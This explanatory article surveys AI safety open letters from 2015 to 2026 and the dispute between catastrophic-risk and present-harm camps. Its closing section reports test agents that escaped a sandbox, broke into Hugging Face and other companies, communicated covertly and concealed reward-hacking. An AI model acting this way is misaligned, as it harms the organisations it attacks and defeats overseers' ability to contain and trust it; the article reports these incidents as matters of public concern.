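# Reactions to AI Safety Open Letters, and the Dispute over Catastrophic Risks and Harms to Users

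## What are AI safety open letters, and who argues about them?

An AI safety open letter is a public text, usually short, in which many signatories make a claim or demand about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). One of the first to attract wide attention appeared in January 2015. Two more followed in the spring of 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. Since September 2025, organisers have published a new one every few months. The signatories include Nobel laureates, computer scientists, former heads of government and the chief executives of frontier companies, which are firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that develop the most capable general AI models.

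Some of these people warn that AI could kill everyone. Others in the field think this is very unlikely, or suspect the companies of advertising their own power. Much of the dispute is about the distraction claim, which is that warnings of extinction take attention, money or lawmaking away from harms AI already causes.

### What the signatories asked for

In January 2015, the signatories of an open letter called for research on making capable AI systems robust and beneficial, which they explained as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter came out of a private conference that the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, had run with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of both organisations, paid for the conference, as CRASSH, another Cambridge research centre, noted that week. In the letter, the Future of Life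 Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the signatories were hopeful. They wrote that an end to disease and poverty was conceivable and mentioned "potential pitfalls" only in general terms. They did not mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down.

The request was mild enough to attract signatures from people who would later disagree about much else. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI. LeCun was then head of Facebook's AI laboratory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that machines smarter than people could wipe out humanity, also signed. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) listed over 70 names on 11 January, the day of its release.

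Eight years later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. It would not apply to other AI research or to products already on the market. The letter cited risks ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization". During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

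The Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It has no deadline or addressee and requests no particular action. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, had proposed the one-sentence form because people who would quarrel over a longer text might still agree on it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but no leader of Meta did. Complex's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Warn* reported more than 300 names on the first day. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers added that the world must also deal with the damage AI was already doing, and the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use and misinformation, none of which the statement mentions.

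In the next letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (4 June 2024), 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to stop enforcing contracts that forbid criticism over risks. They also asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to protect people from retaliation if they go public after other routes have failed. These demands concern whether insiders can speak and don't depend on how likely extinction is.

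In September 2025, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, released the "Global Call for AI Red Lines" as the UN General Assembly opened, according to AFP's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). They wanted governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* found that staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed, but none of the three chief executives had. Newser's *Nobel Laureates Demand 'Red Lines' on AI* listed mass unemployment, engineered pandemics and human rights abuses among the dangers the signatories raised. CoinGeek reported that the possible red lines on the organisers' website included bans on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, and on the uncontrolled release of software agents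 able to disrupt critical infrastructure. Governments already have the means for mass surveillance, so the call covers present dangers as well as future ones.

Five later texts differ more from one another. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) reported that the Future of Life Institute released a statement against superintelligence on 22 October 2025. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. The signatories want to prohibit its development until scientists broadly agree that the work is safe and the public strongly supports it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) unites trade unions, religious bodies and child-safety groups behind the general demand that people stay in charge of AI.

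*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), by employees of frontier companies, is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems and progress could become too fast for humans to control. The employees want the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing such development, but Fortune (2026) pointed out that they do not ask any company to slow down now. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) calls on developers to keep models capable of cyberattacks off the internet by default. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose contact addresses belong to the Center for AI Safety, rejects one company's claim to be the safe one.

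| Date | Letter | Organiser | Demand or claim | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2015 | Research-priorities letter | Future of Life Institute | More research on robust and beneficial AI | 11,251 (6 September 2026) |
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Future of Life Institute | Six-month halt to training above GPT-4 | 31,810 (3 August 2026) |
| 30 May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Center for AI Safety | Extinction risk as a global priority | More than 300 (30 May 2023) |
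| 4 June 2024 | "Right to Warn" letter | Current and former company staff | Freedom for staff to raise risks | 13 (4 June 2024) |
| 22 September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | CeSIA, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI | International red lines by the end of 2026 | More than 200 (22 September 2025) |
| 22 October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | Conditional ban on superintelligence | 134,015 (6 September 2026) |
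| March 2026 | *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Coalition including the Future of Life Institute | Humans in charge of AI | 42 organisations; total for individuals hidden (6 September 2026) |
| 28 July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | Employees of frontier companies | Tools to slow automated AI research later | 1,171 (29 July 2026) |
| 13 October 2026 | Containment letter | Academic AI and security researchers | Isolation of cyber-capable models; public record of failures | 420 (13 October 2026) |
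| November 2026 | *The MisAnthropic Statement* | Center for AI Safety | Rejection of Anthropic's safety claims | 92 (18 November 2026) |

### What a signature can and cannot tell

Organisers of these letters often want to make private opinion visible. The Center for AI Safety explained in 2023 that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a list of names would create "common knowledge" of how many were concerned. Common knowledge means that each person knows the others are worried and that the others know this too, so a researcher who fears ridicule no longer has to speak first. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, the organisers said they hoped to bring the subject "further into the overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice in public without seeming like cranks. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave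 a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026.

Famous signatories also attract reporters. The 2015 letter got a lot of attention for a text of a few paragraphs that asks for more research. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, a notice on the Future of Life Institute's website, listed coverage by thirteen outlets, including the BBC and CNBC.

Open letters are not binding. A chief executive who signs one takes on no duty, and the company or government it addresses does not have to respond. Employees who sign do not commit their employers, and those who left comments on *Pacing the Frontier* did so in a personal capacity.

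Readers can't tell from a list or count of signatories why each person signed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beneath *Pacing the Frontier* that humanity must coordinate to slow the race if it is to survive. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panic. Organisers can't speak for their signatories either. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) opens with a disclaimer that the answers don't necessarily reflect the views of those who signed.

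The totals in the table measure different things, too. Members of the public could sign the pause letter online, whereas only employees of frontier companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier*. Its 1,171 names may therefore be stronger evidence of opinion inside the industry than a hundred thousand names from the public. The letters also differ in how signatures are checked. The Future of Life Institute (2016) describes an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by its staff. It labels signatories "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have declared their signature in public.

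Signature counts also change over time. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), a Greek news report, put the scientists' containment letter at 499 signatures six days after its release. The pause letter's total seems to have fallen. Longterm Wiki's copy of the page from February 2026 shows 33,705 signatures, about 1,900 more than the page showed in August. The removal of false or duplicate names could explain the difference, but "over 30,000" is the safer figure.

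### Kinds of harm

People on every side of this dispute use its terms loosely, which makes some disagreements look larger than they are. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but can never again decide their own future. Catastrophic risk is a broader term that covers harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the failure of critical infrastructure, with existential risk as the extreme case. Someone can therefore take catastrophic risk from AI seriously and still think extinction is far-fetched.

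Present harms are all the harms that AI does now, such as discrimination by automated decisions, surveillance, exploited labour and fraud. User harms are the present harms that people suffer through their own use of an AI product, as when a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself. If a bank's software wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person suffers a present harm but not a user harm, because the bank was using the product. Neither the 2015 letter nor the two 2023 letters mention user harms, although the liability rules that the pause letter's signatories wanted could have covered them.

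Slogans on both sides exaggerate the divide between present harms and catastrophic risks. By autumn 2026, several companies had disclosed that their models had got out of poorly sealed test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. The break-ins harmed those organisations, and the scientists who signed the containment letter in October also took them as a reason to expect "far more damaging" incidents in critical infrastructure.

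### The two communities and their neighbours

The AI safety community is made up of researchers and campaigners mainly concerned with catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Its researchers study alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. They also test models for dangerous abilities and work on ways to contain them. Many are at non-profits such as the Center for AI Safety or at university centres in Berkeley and Cambridge. Others work at the frontier companies. Google's vice-president for AI safety and alignment and Meta's director of alignment both signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

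Much of the community's money comes from a few technology fortunes. Tallinn, who paid for the 2015 conference, was also an early investor in DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory. Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. AI companies pay their own safety teams. These ties make outsiders suspect regulatory capture, in which companies get the rules meant to restrain them written in their favor.

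The AI ethics community is mainly concerned with present harms and with who holds power over AI. Its members study biased data, surveillance, the working conditions of people who label training material, and the concentration of control in a few firms. They meet at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, where Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues presented "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" in 2021. The paper argues that ever larger language models absorb the prejudices of their training text, use a great deal of energy, and produce fluent prose that readers mistake for a sign of understanding. Gebru had left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over the paper, and a year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with money from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, among others. Most of the field works at universities, non-profits such as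 Data & Society, and some company teams, with funding largely from charitable foundations and public research bodies.

Many people belong to both communities, or to neither. Laura Weidinger led a 2021 study of the ethical and social risks of language models, and she signed *Pacing the Frontier* as a researcher at Google. The pause letter's organisers cited her study, and their reference list puts "Stochastic Parrots" directly above Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book that did most to spread the fear of machines escaping human control. The computer-security academics who signed the containment letter need not belong to either community, nor do the actors' and teachers' unions behind the Pro-Human declaration have to.

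A third group thinks both communities exaggerate. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen dismissed fears that AI will kill humanity, ruin society through harmful speech, take everyone's jobs or deepen inequality. Some who share this outlook call themselves accelerationists, because they want the technology to advance faster. LeCun agrees with them at least about extinction. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports his view that the break-ins of 2026 were mainly failures of engineering.

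People on opposite sides of these disputes sometimes sign the same statement. Guillaume Verdon, who helped found the accelerationist movement under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, signed the MisAnthropic Statement. So did Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who has spent years attacking the ideas that Soares and his colleagues draw on.

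## How did critics and supporters respond to the letters of 2023?

The pause letter came out on 28 March 2023. Within three days, researchers who studied AI's present harms had argued that its organisers were worrying about the wrong things, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who shared the organisers' worry, had argued that a six-month pause was far too little. The Statement on AI Risk drew further criticism in May, and by June the critics included the journal *Nature* and the prominent machine learning researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun.

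According to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, impostors signed the pause letter at its launch as OpenAI head Sam Altman, Xi Jinping and LeCun. The Future of Life Institute removed the false names and stopped showing new signatures until its staff had checked them. Some real signatories immediately qualified their support. Emad Mostaque, who then ran the image-generation company Stability AI, tweeted that he didn't think a six-month pause was the best idea.

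### "Hype" and "misdirection"

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, replied on 29 March in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, with a piece titled *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed with the signatories that misinformation, the effect on labour and safety were three of the main risks of AI. But they complained that the signatories had chosen a speculative version of each risk and overlooked the version already hurting people.

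The signatories feared that machines would flood the world with propaganda. Kapoor and Narayanan answered that the hard part had always been spreading falsehoods, not producing them. They worried more about people trusting chatbots too much. The technology site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. On jobs, they expected AI to shift power from workers to companies rather than make everyone redundant. Companies had already used artists' work without payment, and some workers earned less than two dollars an hour filtering toxic text for ChatGPT. In response to the fear of losing control of civilisation, they pointed to a more immediate security problem, that hackers could hijack an AI assistant to steal its user's data or spread a computer worm. The models of early 2023 were already vulnerable.

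They also thought a pause was the wrong remedy and preferred to regulate each use of AI through product-safety and consumer-protection law. They argued that a pause would do nothing about products already on the market, and they doubted that anyone could contain a technology so cheap and widely understood. As an example, they said that a model in the same class as GPT-3, OpenAI's flagship of 2020, could run on a MacBook Air. This example is weaker than it looks, because the pause covered only the training of models beyond GPT-4, which nobody could do on a laptop. Their remark that costs were falling fast is a better argument, but it applies more to a long pause than to a six-month one.

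Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" replied on 31 March through Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They liked some of the recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media, which they had proposed in 2021, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They argued that phrases like "powerful digital minds" lead people to imagine a thinking being behind the text, trust the output too readily, and blame the machine for harm that is the responsibility of the company that built it.

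Some critics traced the letter's priorities to longtermism, roughly the view that people in the far future deserve as much moral weight as people alive now. They said longtermists ignore harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and answer for what their products generate. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, including migrants facing "digital border walls" and moderators with post-traumatic stress.

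DAIR's claim that the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms" is slightly overstated. DAIR lists synthetic media among those harms, and the letter proposed a measure against it, watermarking, which DAIR had just praised. The claim is more accurate about the other harms, since the signatories asked for nothing on behalf of underpaid data workers or artists.

Some of the anger arose because the pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support. Bender tweeted that the risks she and her colleagues had described "have never been about 'too powerful AI'". Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, objected on more practical grounds in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. A moratorium needs a threshold that someone can check, and the proposed one lacked it. She added, "Ignoring active harms right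 now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, told Vice that the letter was "essentially misdirection". She wanted more openness from companies about their training data, and laws on where and when people may use language models. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies how AI affects society, thought the letter distracted from enforcing rules immediately. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, had warned AI companies about false claims a month earlier. On 15 May, after Geoffrey Hinton had begun to speak publicly about the dangers, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute asked people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". These critics all assumed that attention to one danger comes at the expense of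 another, but researchers tested this assumption only later.

### "Shut it all down"

Yudkowsky (2023), by contrast, refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked "for too little to solve it". In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough–We Need to Shut It All Down*, an essay that *TIME* published on 29 March, he said that he respected the signatories and that a six-month moratorium would be better than none. But while the letter discussed machines that compete with humans at general tasks, he was concerned with what happens once machines are smarter than humans, and he expected everyone to die if development went ahead. He wanted large training runs to stop everywhere, and thought nuclear-armed countries should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent them.

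He argued that a demand this large could succeed only if policymakers understood that their own children would otherwise die too, so he saw no point in softening it. A reporter soon raised the essay at a White House press briefing. Some people who shared his fears were dismayed, and one reader objected that he was asking governments to commit in advance to military strikes, even against nuclear powers.

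If Yudkowsky was right about the danger, his complaint about the pause letter is hard to answer, because nobody claimed that researchers could learn to control a superintelligence in six months. But his own proposal makes sense only if catastrophe is nearly certain. A government that put the risk at a few per cent might reasonably want audits and a pause but refuse to risk a nuclear war.

### Replies to the Statement on AI Risk

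The Statement was a single sentence that proposed no policy, so critics disputed its premise that extinction belongs among the world's priorities. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* on 30 May, the day the Statement came out. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Jeremy Howard co-founded fast.ai, which teaches machine learning. Narayanan wrote this piece without Kapoor.

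Lazar and his co-authors argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. If the signatories believed that existing AI systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once. The company heads had not done so, so the critics concluded that most signatories presumably thought the danger was some way off and depended on a scientific advance that nobody could predict. In that case, the critics argued, the harms already happening should come first. They also doubted that people who failed to deal with current harms would manage later ones.

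They added that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever people feared from a rogue AI, and much sooner. They conceded that the progress of 2023 had perhaps made extinction more likely, and they wanted extreme risks to be part of the conversation without dominating it.

A signatory could reply that a risk can be a priority before it is imminent. Governments prepare for pandemics between pandemics because the preparation takes years, and someone who thinks alignment research is slow can say the same about AI. Lazar and colleagues wanted to concentrate on "the things we can study, understand and control", which meant existing systems, their immediate successors and the institutions around them. So the disagreement is partly about whether anyone can do useful work now on machines that don't exist yet. Yudkowsky had already accepted the other side of their dilemma, that the risk is imminent,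 and called for a shutdown.

Other critics focused on who had signed. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction'*, Luccioni again used the word "misdirection", this time about companies such as OpenAI, which she thought wanted to draw attention away from data consent and false output. Bender called the Statement a "media stunt". Altman had said a week earlier that OpenAI might "cease operations" in the European Union because of the planned AI Act. Whether the companies' warnings were self-serving became a separate dispute. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist and fellow at Mozilla, asked why something had to be an existential risk to matter.

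In June, Nature ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors feared that the image of an all-powerful machine would make countries compete to develop and control AI. In their view, this competition would encourage investment, weaken the case for regulating the industry and add to an existing military arms race. They also objected that doomsday talk let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

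The first of these arguments implies that the warnings make AI more dangerous, not just that they are a distraction. Any such effect is hard to separate from other causes. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had announced that "a race starts today" when he launched the company's AI search engine that February, before either letter was published.

Similar criticism followed the editorial. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which Guillaume Lajoie, Dhanya Sridhar and others wrote that summer, argued that making extinction a global priority would probably distract from other dangers. Lajoie and Sridhar belong to Mila, the Montreal institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both letters. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* listed harms including wrongful arrests, defamation, deepfake pornography and discrimination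 in housing.

Ng and LeCun, by contrast, thought the danger itself was implausible. Ng, who had co-founded Google's deep-learning team, replied to the Statement a week later in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023). He wrote that he respected some of the scientists who had signed, but he called for a conversation about realistic risks. LeCun accepted that human-level AI was coming, but in a public debate against Bengio that June he said, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." This assumes that developers would recognise the danger in time and that competition would let them stop. The pause letter's signatories doubted the second assumption, which is why they had described an "out-of-control race".

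### The case for working on both

Some signatories replied that they cared about present harms as well. At a press conference on 29 March, Bengio said governments needed six months to understand and audit the new systems. He also warned of a dangerous concentration of power and of tools that could destabilise democracy. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said the current risk was that "we lose control to a bunch of unelected people in tech companies". DAIR had made much the same complaint, but it also objected to leaving the decisions to academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio described himself as "fundamentally optimistic" and called for more work by social scientists and for a treaty like those on nuclear weapons.

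In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *TIME* on 10 August, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued that people should discuss both kinds of harm, and that work on AI's current problems could also help to prevent extinction threats. Jan Brauner was a doctoral researcher at Oxford and Alan Chan a doctoral student at Mila. Some of that spring's demands fit this argument. The pause letter's signatories wanted outside experts to audit advanced models, DAIR wanted companies to document them, and a single law could require both.

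Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded the Cambridge centre behind the 2015 conference, and the historian Matthew Connelly replied to *Nature* in July. In Price and Connelly (2023), *Nature and the Machines*, they accused the journal of ignoring the consequences of being wrong, and argued that an influential journal should consider what happens if a danger is real before telling people to stop discussing it. This is a good reply to anyone who admits some risk of extinction but wants to discuss it later. It is a weaker reply to Ng or LeCun, who thought the risk implausible, and it leaves open how much this discussion hurts people whom AI is harming now.

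### Why experts signed

The press often quoted Musk and Tegmark but paid little attention to most other signatories. To hear from the others, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), emailed 143 people for *Why They're Worried*, including the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly all the early signatories from MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories.

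Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe anybody who signed expected a pause. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the exceptions. He thought even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

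Most supporters wanted the letter to get attention from developers, regulators or the public. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably in new situations, said he would be happy if it drew attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, hoped it would give companies "some cover" for being cautious, since a company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals.

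The interviewees' own worries were often close to those of the letter's critics. Most mentioned lost jobs. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist in Bristol, was angry that content moderators in poor countries get low pay and no psychological support, a complaint that recurs in DAIR's reply. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, mentioned a person in Belgium who died by suicide, possibly after encouragement from a chatbot, which would be a harm to a user.

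The paper is coursework that was not peer-reviewed, and people who answer such an email may differ from those who don't. The Future of Life Institute had also approached hundreds of experts personally before publication, so these early signatories can't represent the tens of thousands who signed online afterwards. Struckman and Kupiec warn that their sample is small and biased. Still, DAIR had been dismayed that so many computing professionals signed a longtermist text, and this evidence suggests that a good number signed despite reservations about it. That does not fully answer the critics, because newspaper readers could not see those reservations.

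### "Ethics" and "Alignment"

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) examined the dispute in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, posted in December and revised in September 2024. They describe how each camp portrays the other, using published articles, open letters and social media posts, but no survey or interviews. Their essay can therefore show that people made certain accusations, but not how many believed them. They also withheld some references to protect individuals, so readers can't check every accusation. They capitalize "Ethics" and "Alignment" to mark two stereotypes, which they reject, corresponding roughly to the AI ethics and AI safety communities.

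People in Ethics describe Alignment as a closed circle of affluent, highly educated white men who put probabilities on catastrophe without evidence. They argue that these men fixate on extinction because it is the only harm from AI that would also affect them. Some critics trace this outlook to eugenics and use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements, from transhumanism to longtermism. Critics also accuse Alignment of drawing money, students and officials away from present harms, and of ignoring researchers who had warned about those harms for years and whose careers sometimes suffered for it.

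People in Alignment complain that people in Ethics answer them with insults instead of arguments. Critics have called their concern a fetish and a pseudo-religion, and have dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect" without asking whether the models could become the basis of autonomous agents. People in Alignment compare working only on biased algorithms to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. They consider the TESCREAL charge unfair because it lumps distinct ideas together and because preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people trying to prevent it believe. Some dispute that Ethics is short of resources.

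Bristow and colleagues suggest that this dispute stems from a disagreement about probability. Alignment researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control. Ethics researchers think this is very unlikely, or even impossible, in the foreseeable future. This partly explains the bitterness, since people who consider the danger negligible can easily dismiss talk of extinction as marketing or ideology, while those who expect it find the refusal to discuss it reckless. Different values also contribute to the dispute. Alignment researchers tend to count everyone's interests, including those of future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already worst off.

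Yet both camps think technology companies usually neglect their responsibilities, and they support many of the same policies. Many people fit neither description, such as Winfield and Vardi, who signed the pause letter but worried mainly about the present.

### What followed

No frontier company announced a pause and no government imposed one. Google said in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, and released it in December. Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, launched his own AI company in July.

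Politicians took up the subject. Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May, and Bengio and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, followed in July. On 1 and 2 November the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration that mentioned the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

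The order of events makes it hard to tell how much government attention the letters caused. Altman's hearing took place two weeks before the Statement. Lazar and colleagues noted on the day of the Statement's release that 10 Downing Street had already invoked the risk of extinction and that a White House strategy document had mentioned it. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic the week before, so the companies did not need an open letter to reach him. ChatGPT had been on the market since November 2022, and Hinton's warnings were in the news throughout May. The same alarm could have led to both the letters and the hearings. To show that the letters had an effect of their own, a historian would need testimony or records from officials who acted because of one.

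Few of the interviewed signatories had expected a pause, so the lack of one is also weak evidence that the letters failed. Perilli thought nothing else could have drawn so much attention from the press and regulators. Reiner believed that the companies had slowed down somewhat, but he told Struckman and Kupiec that it was "impossible to know" whether they would otherwise have gone faster.

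## How were the warnings of 2025 and 2026 received?

### A conditional ban on superintelligence

No laboratory had paused after the 2023 letter, and its organisers changed their demand. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" on its safety and "strong public buy-in". It set no end date or computing threshold. The organisers did not oppose lesser AI tools, which they said could bring unprecedented health and prosperity. Their worries about superintelligence ranged from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to extinction.

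The signatories were a much odder mix than in 2023. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* named Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two commentators on the American right, alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Evangelical leaders, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the musician will.i.am also signed. "In the past, it's mostly been the nerds versus the nerds," said Max Tegmark, the institute's president. The organisers hoped the conservative names would appeal to Donald Trump's supporters while his staff were loosening limits on AI.

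People signed for different reasons, which the long list of worries allowed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal wasn't a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt asked whether AI also needed to "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising, a complaint about user harms. In *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, a couple who run community projects in New York's Hudson Valley explained that they had held off supporting earlier appeals for a pause but signed this time because they thought a good future required avoiding existential risk from superintelligence.

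The sharpest criticism came from Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball thought that signatories were endorsing a statement that sounded good but would be unpleasant to enforce, because somebody would have to stop every developer in the world, and a global body able to do that would have almost unchecked power. The requirement to establish safety first troubled him most, since he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, agreed with Ball and called the text a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz found this strange because Krishnan did not expect even human-level AI soon, in which case a ban on superintelligence would interrupt very little.

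Scott Alexander, another blogger, replied that people can first establish that they share a goal and work out the means later. Tegmark compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters did not have to define "child" or "labour" before objecting to it. Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. He has a point, because an inspector can see a child in a factory, but nobody can tell before a training run whether the result will be superintelligent. Still, this is an argument against particular ways of enforcing a ban, not a reason to think that building superintelligence as soon as possible would be safer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, acknowledged that the statement was not a detailed policy.

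None of the heads of the leading American AI companies signed, although Tegmark had written to them. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the difference between 2023 and 2025 to a split among people who fear AI. Some think superintelligence is inevitable, so the most careful developer should build it first. Others oppose the race itself. Both groups could sign a sentence about the risk of extinction, but only the second could support a ban on racing.

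Another post, *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, pointed out that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had said they would slow down if they could, and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had wished for more time. On that evidence, they already agreed with most of the text. Yann LeCun, who thought the idea of catastrophe absurd, also accused Amodei of inconsistency. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* quotes LeCun calling it "intellectually dishonest" to warn of the dangers while building the same kind of system.

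Mowshowitz counted 32,214 signatures shortly after the statement's release, and the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 in its coverage. The Future of Life Institute later showed 71,390 on the statement's page, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) try to turn 898 real software flaws into working attacks. According to InfoCom, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model escaped the restricted environment during this test. Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal give a calm account of how it happened. Earlier training had rewarded cheating that nobody noticed. OpenAI then gave the agents some impossible tasks, almost unlimited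 computing power and a poorly secured sandbox (an isolated test environment), and switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. The agents communicated covertly on message boards, broke into outside databases and covered up the cheating.

Other companies then looked at their own records. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its Claude models had broken into real companies, two of which learned of the intrusion only when Anthropic told them. Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents. The Center for AI Safety, in the AI Safety Newsletter issue *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, judged the damage limited but thought the same abilities could cause much more. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot".

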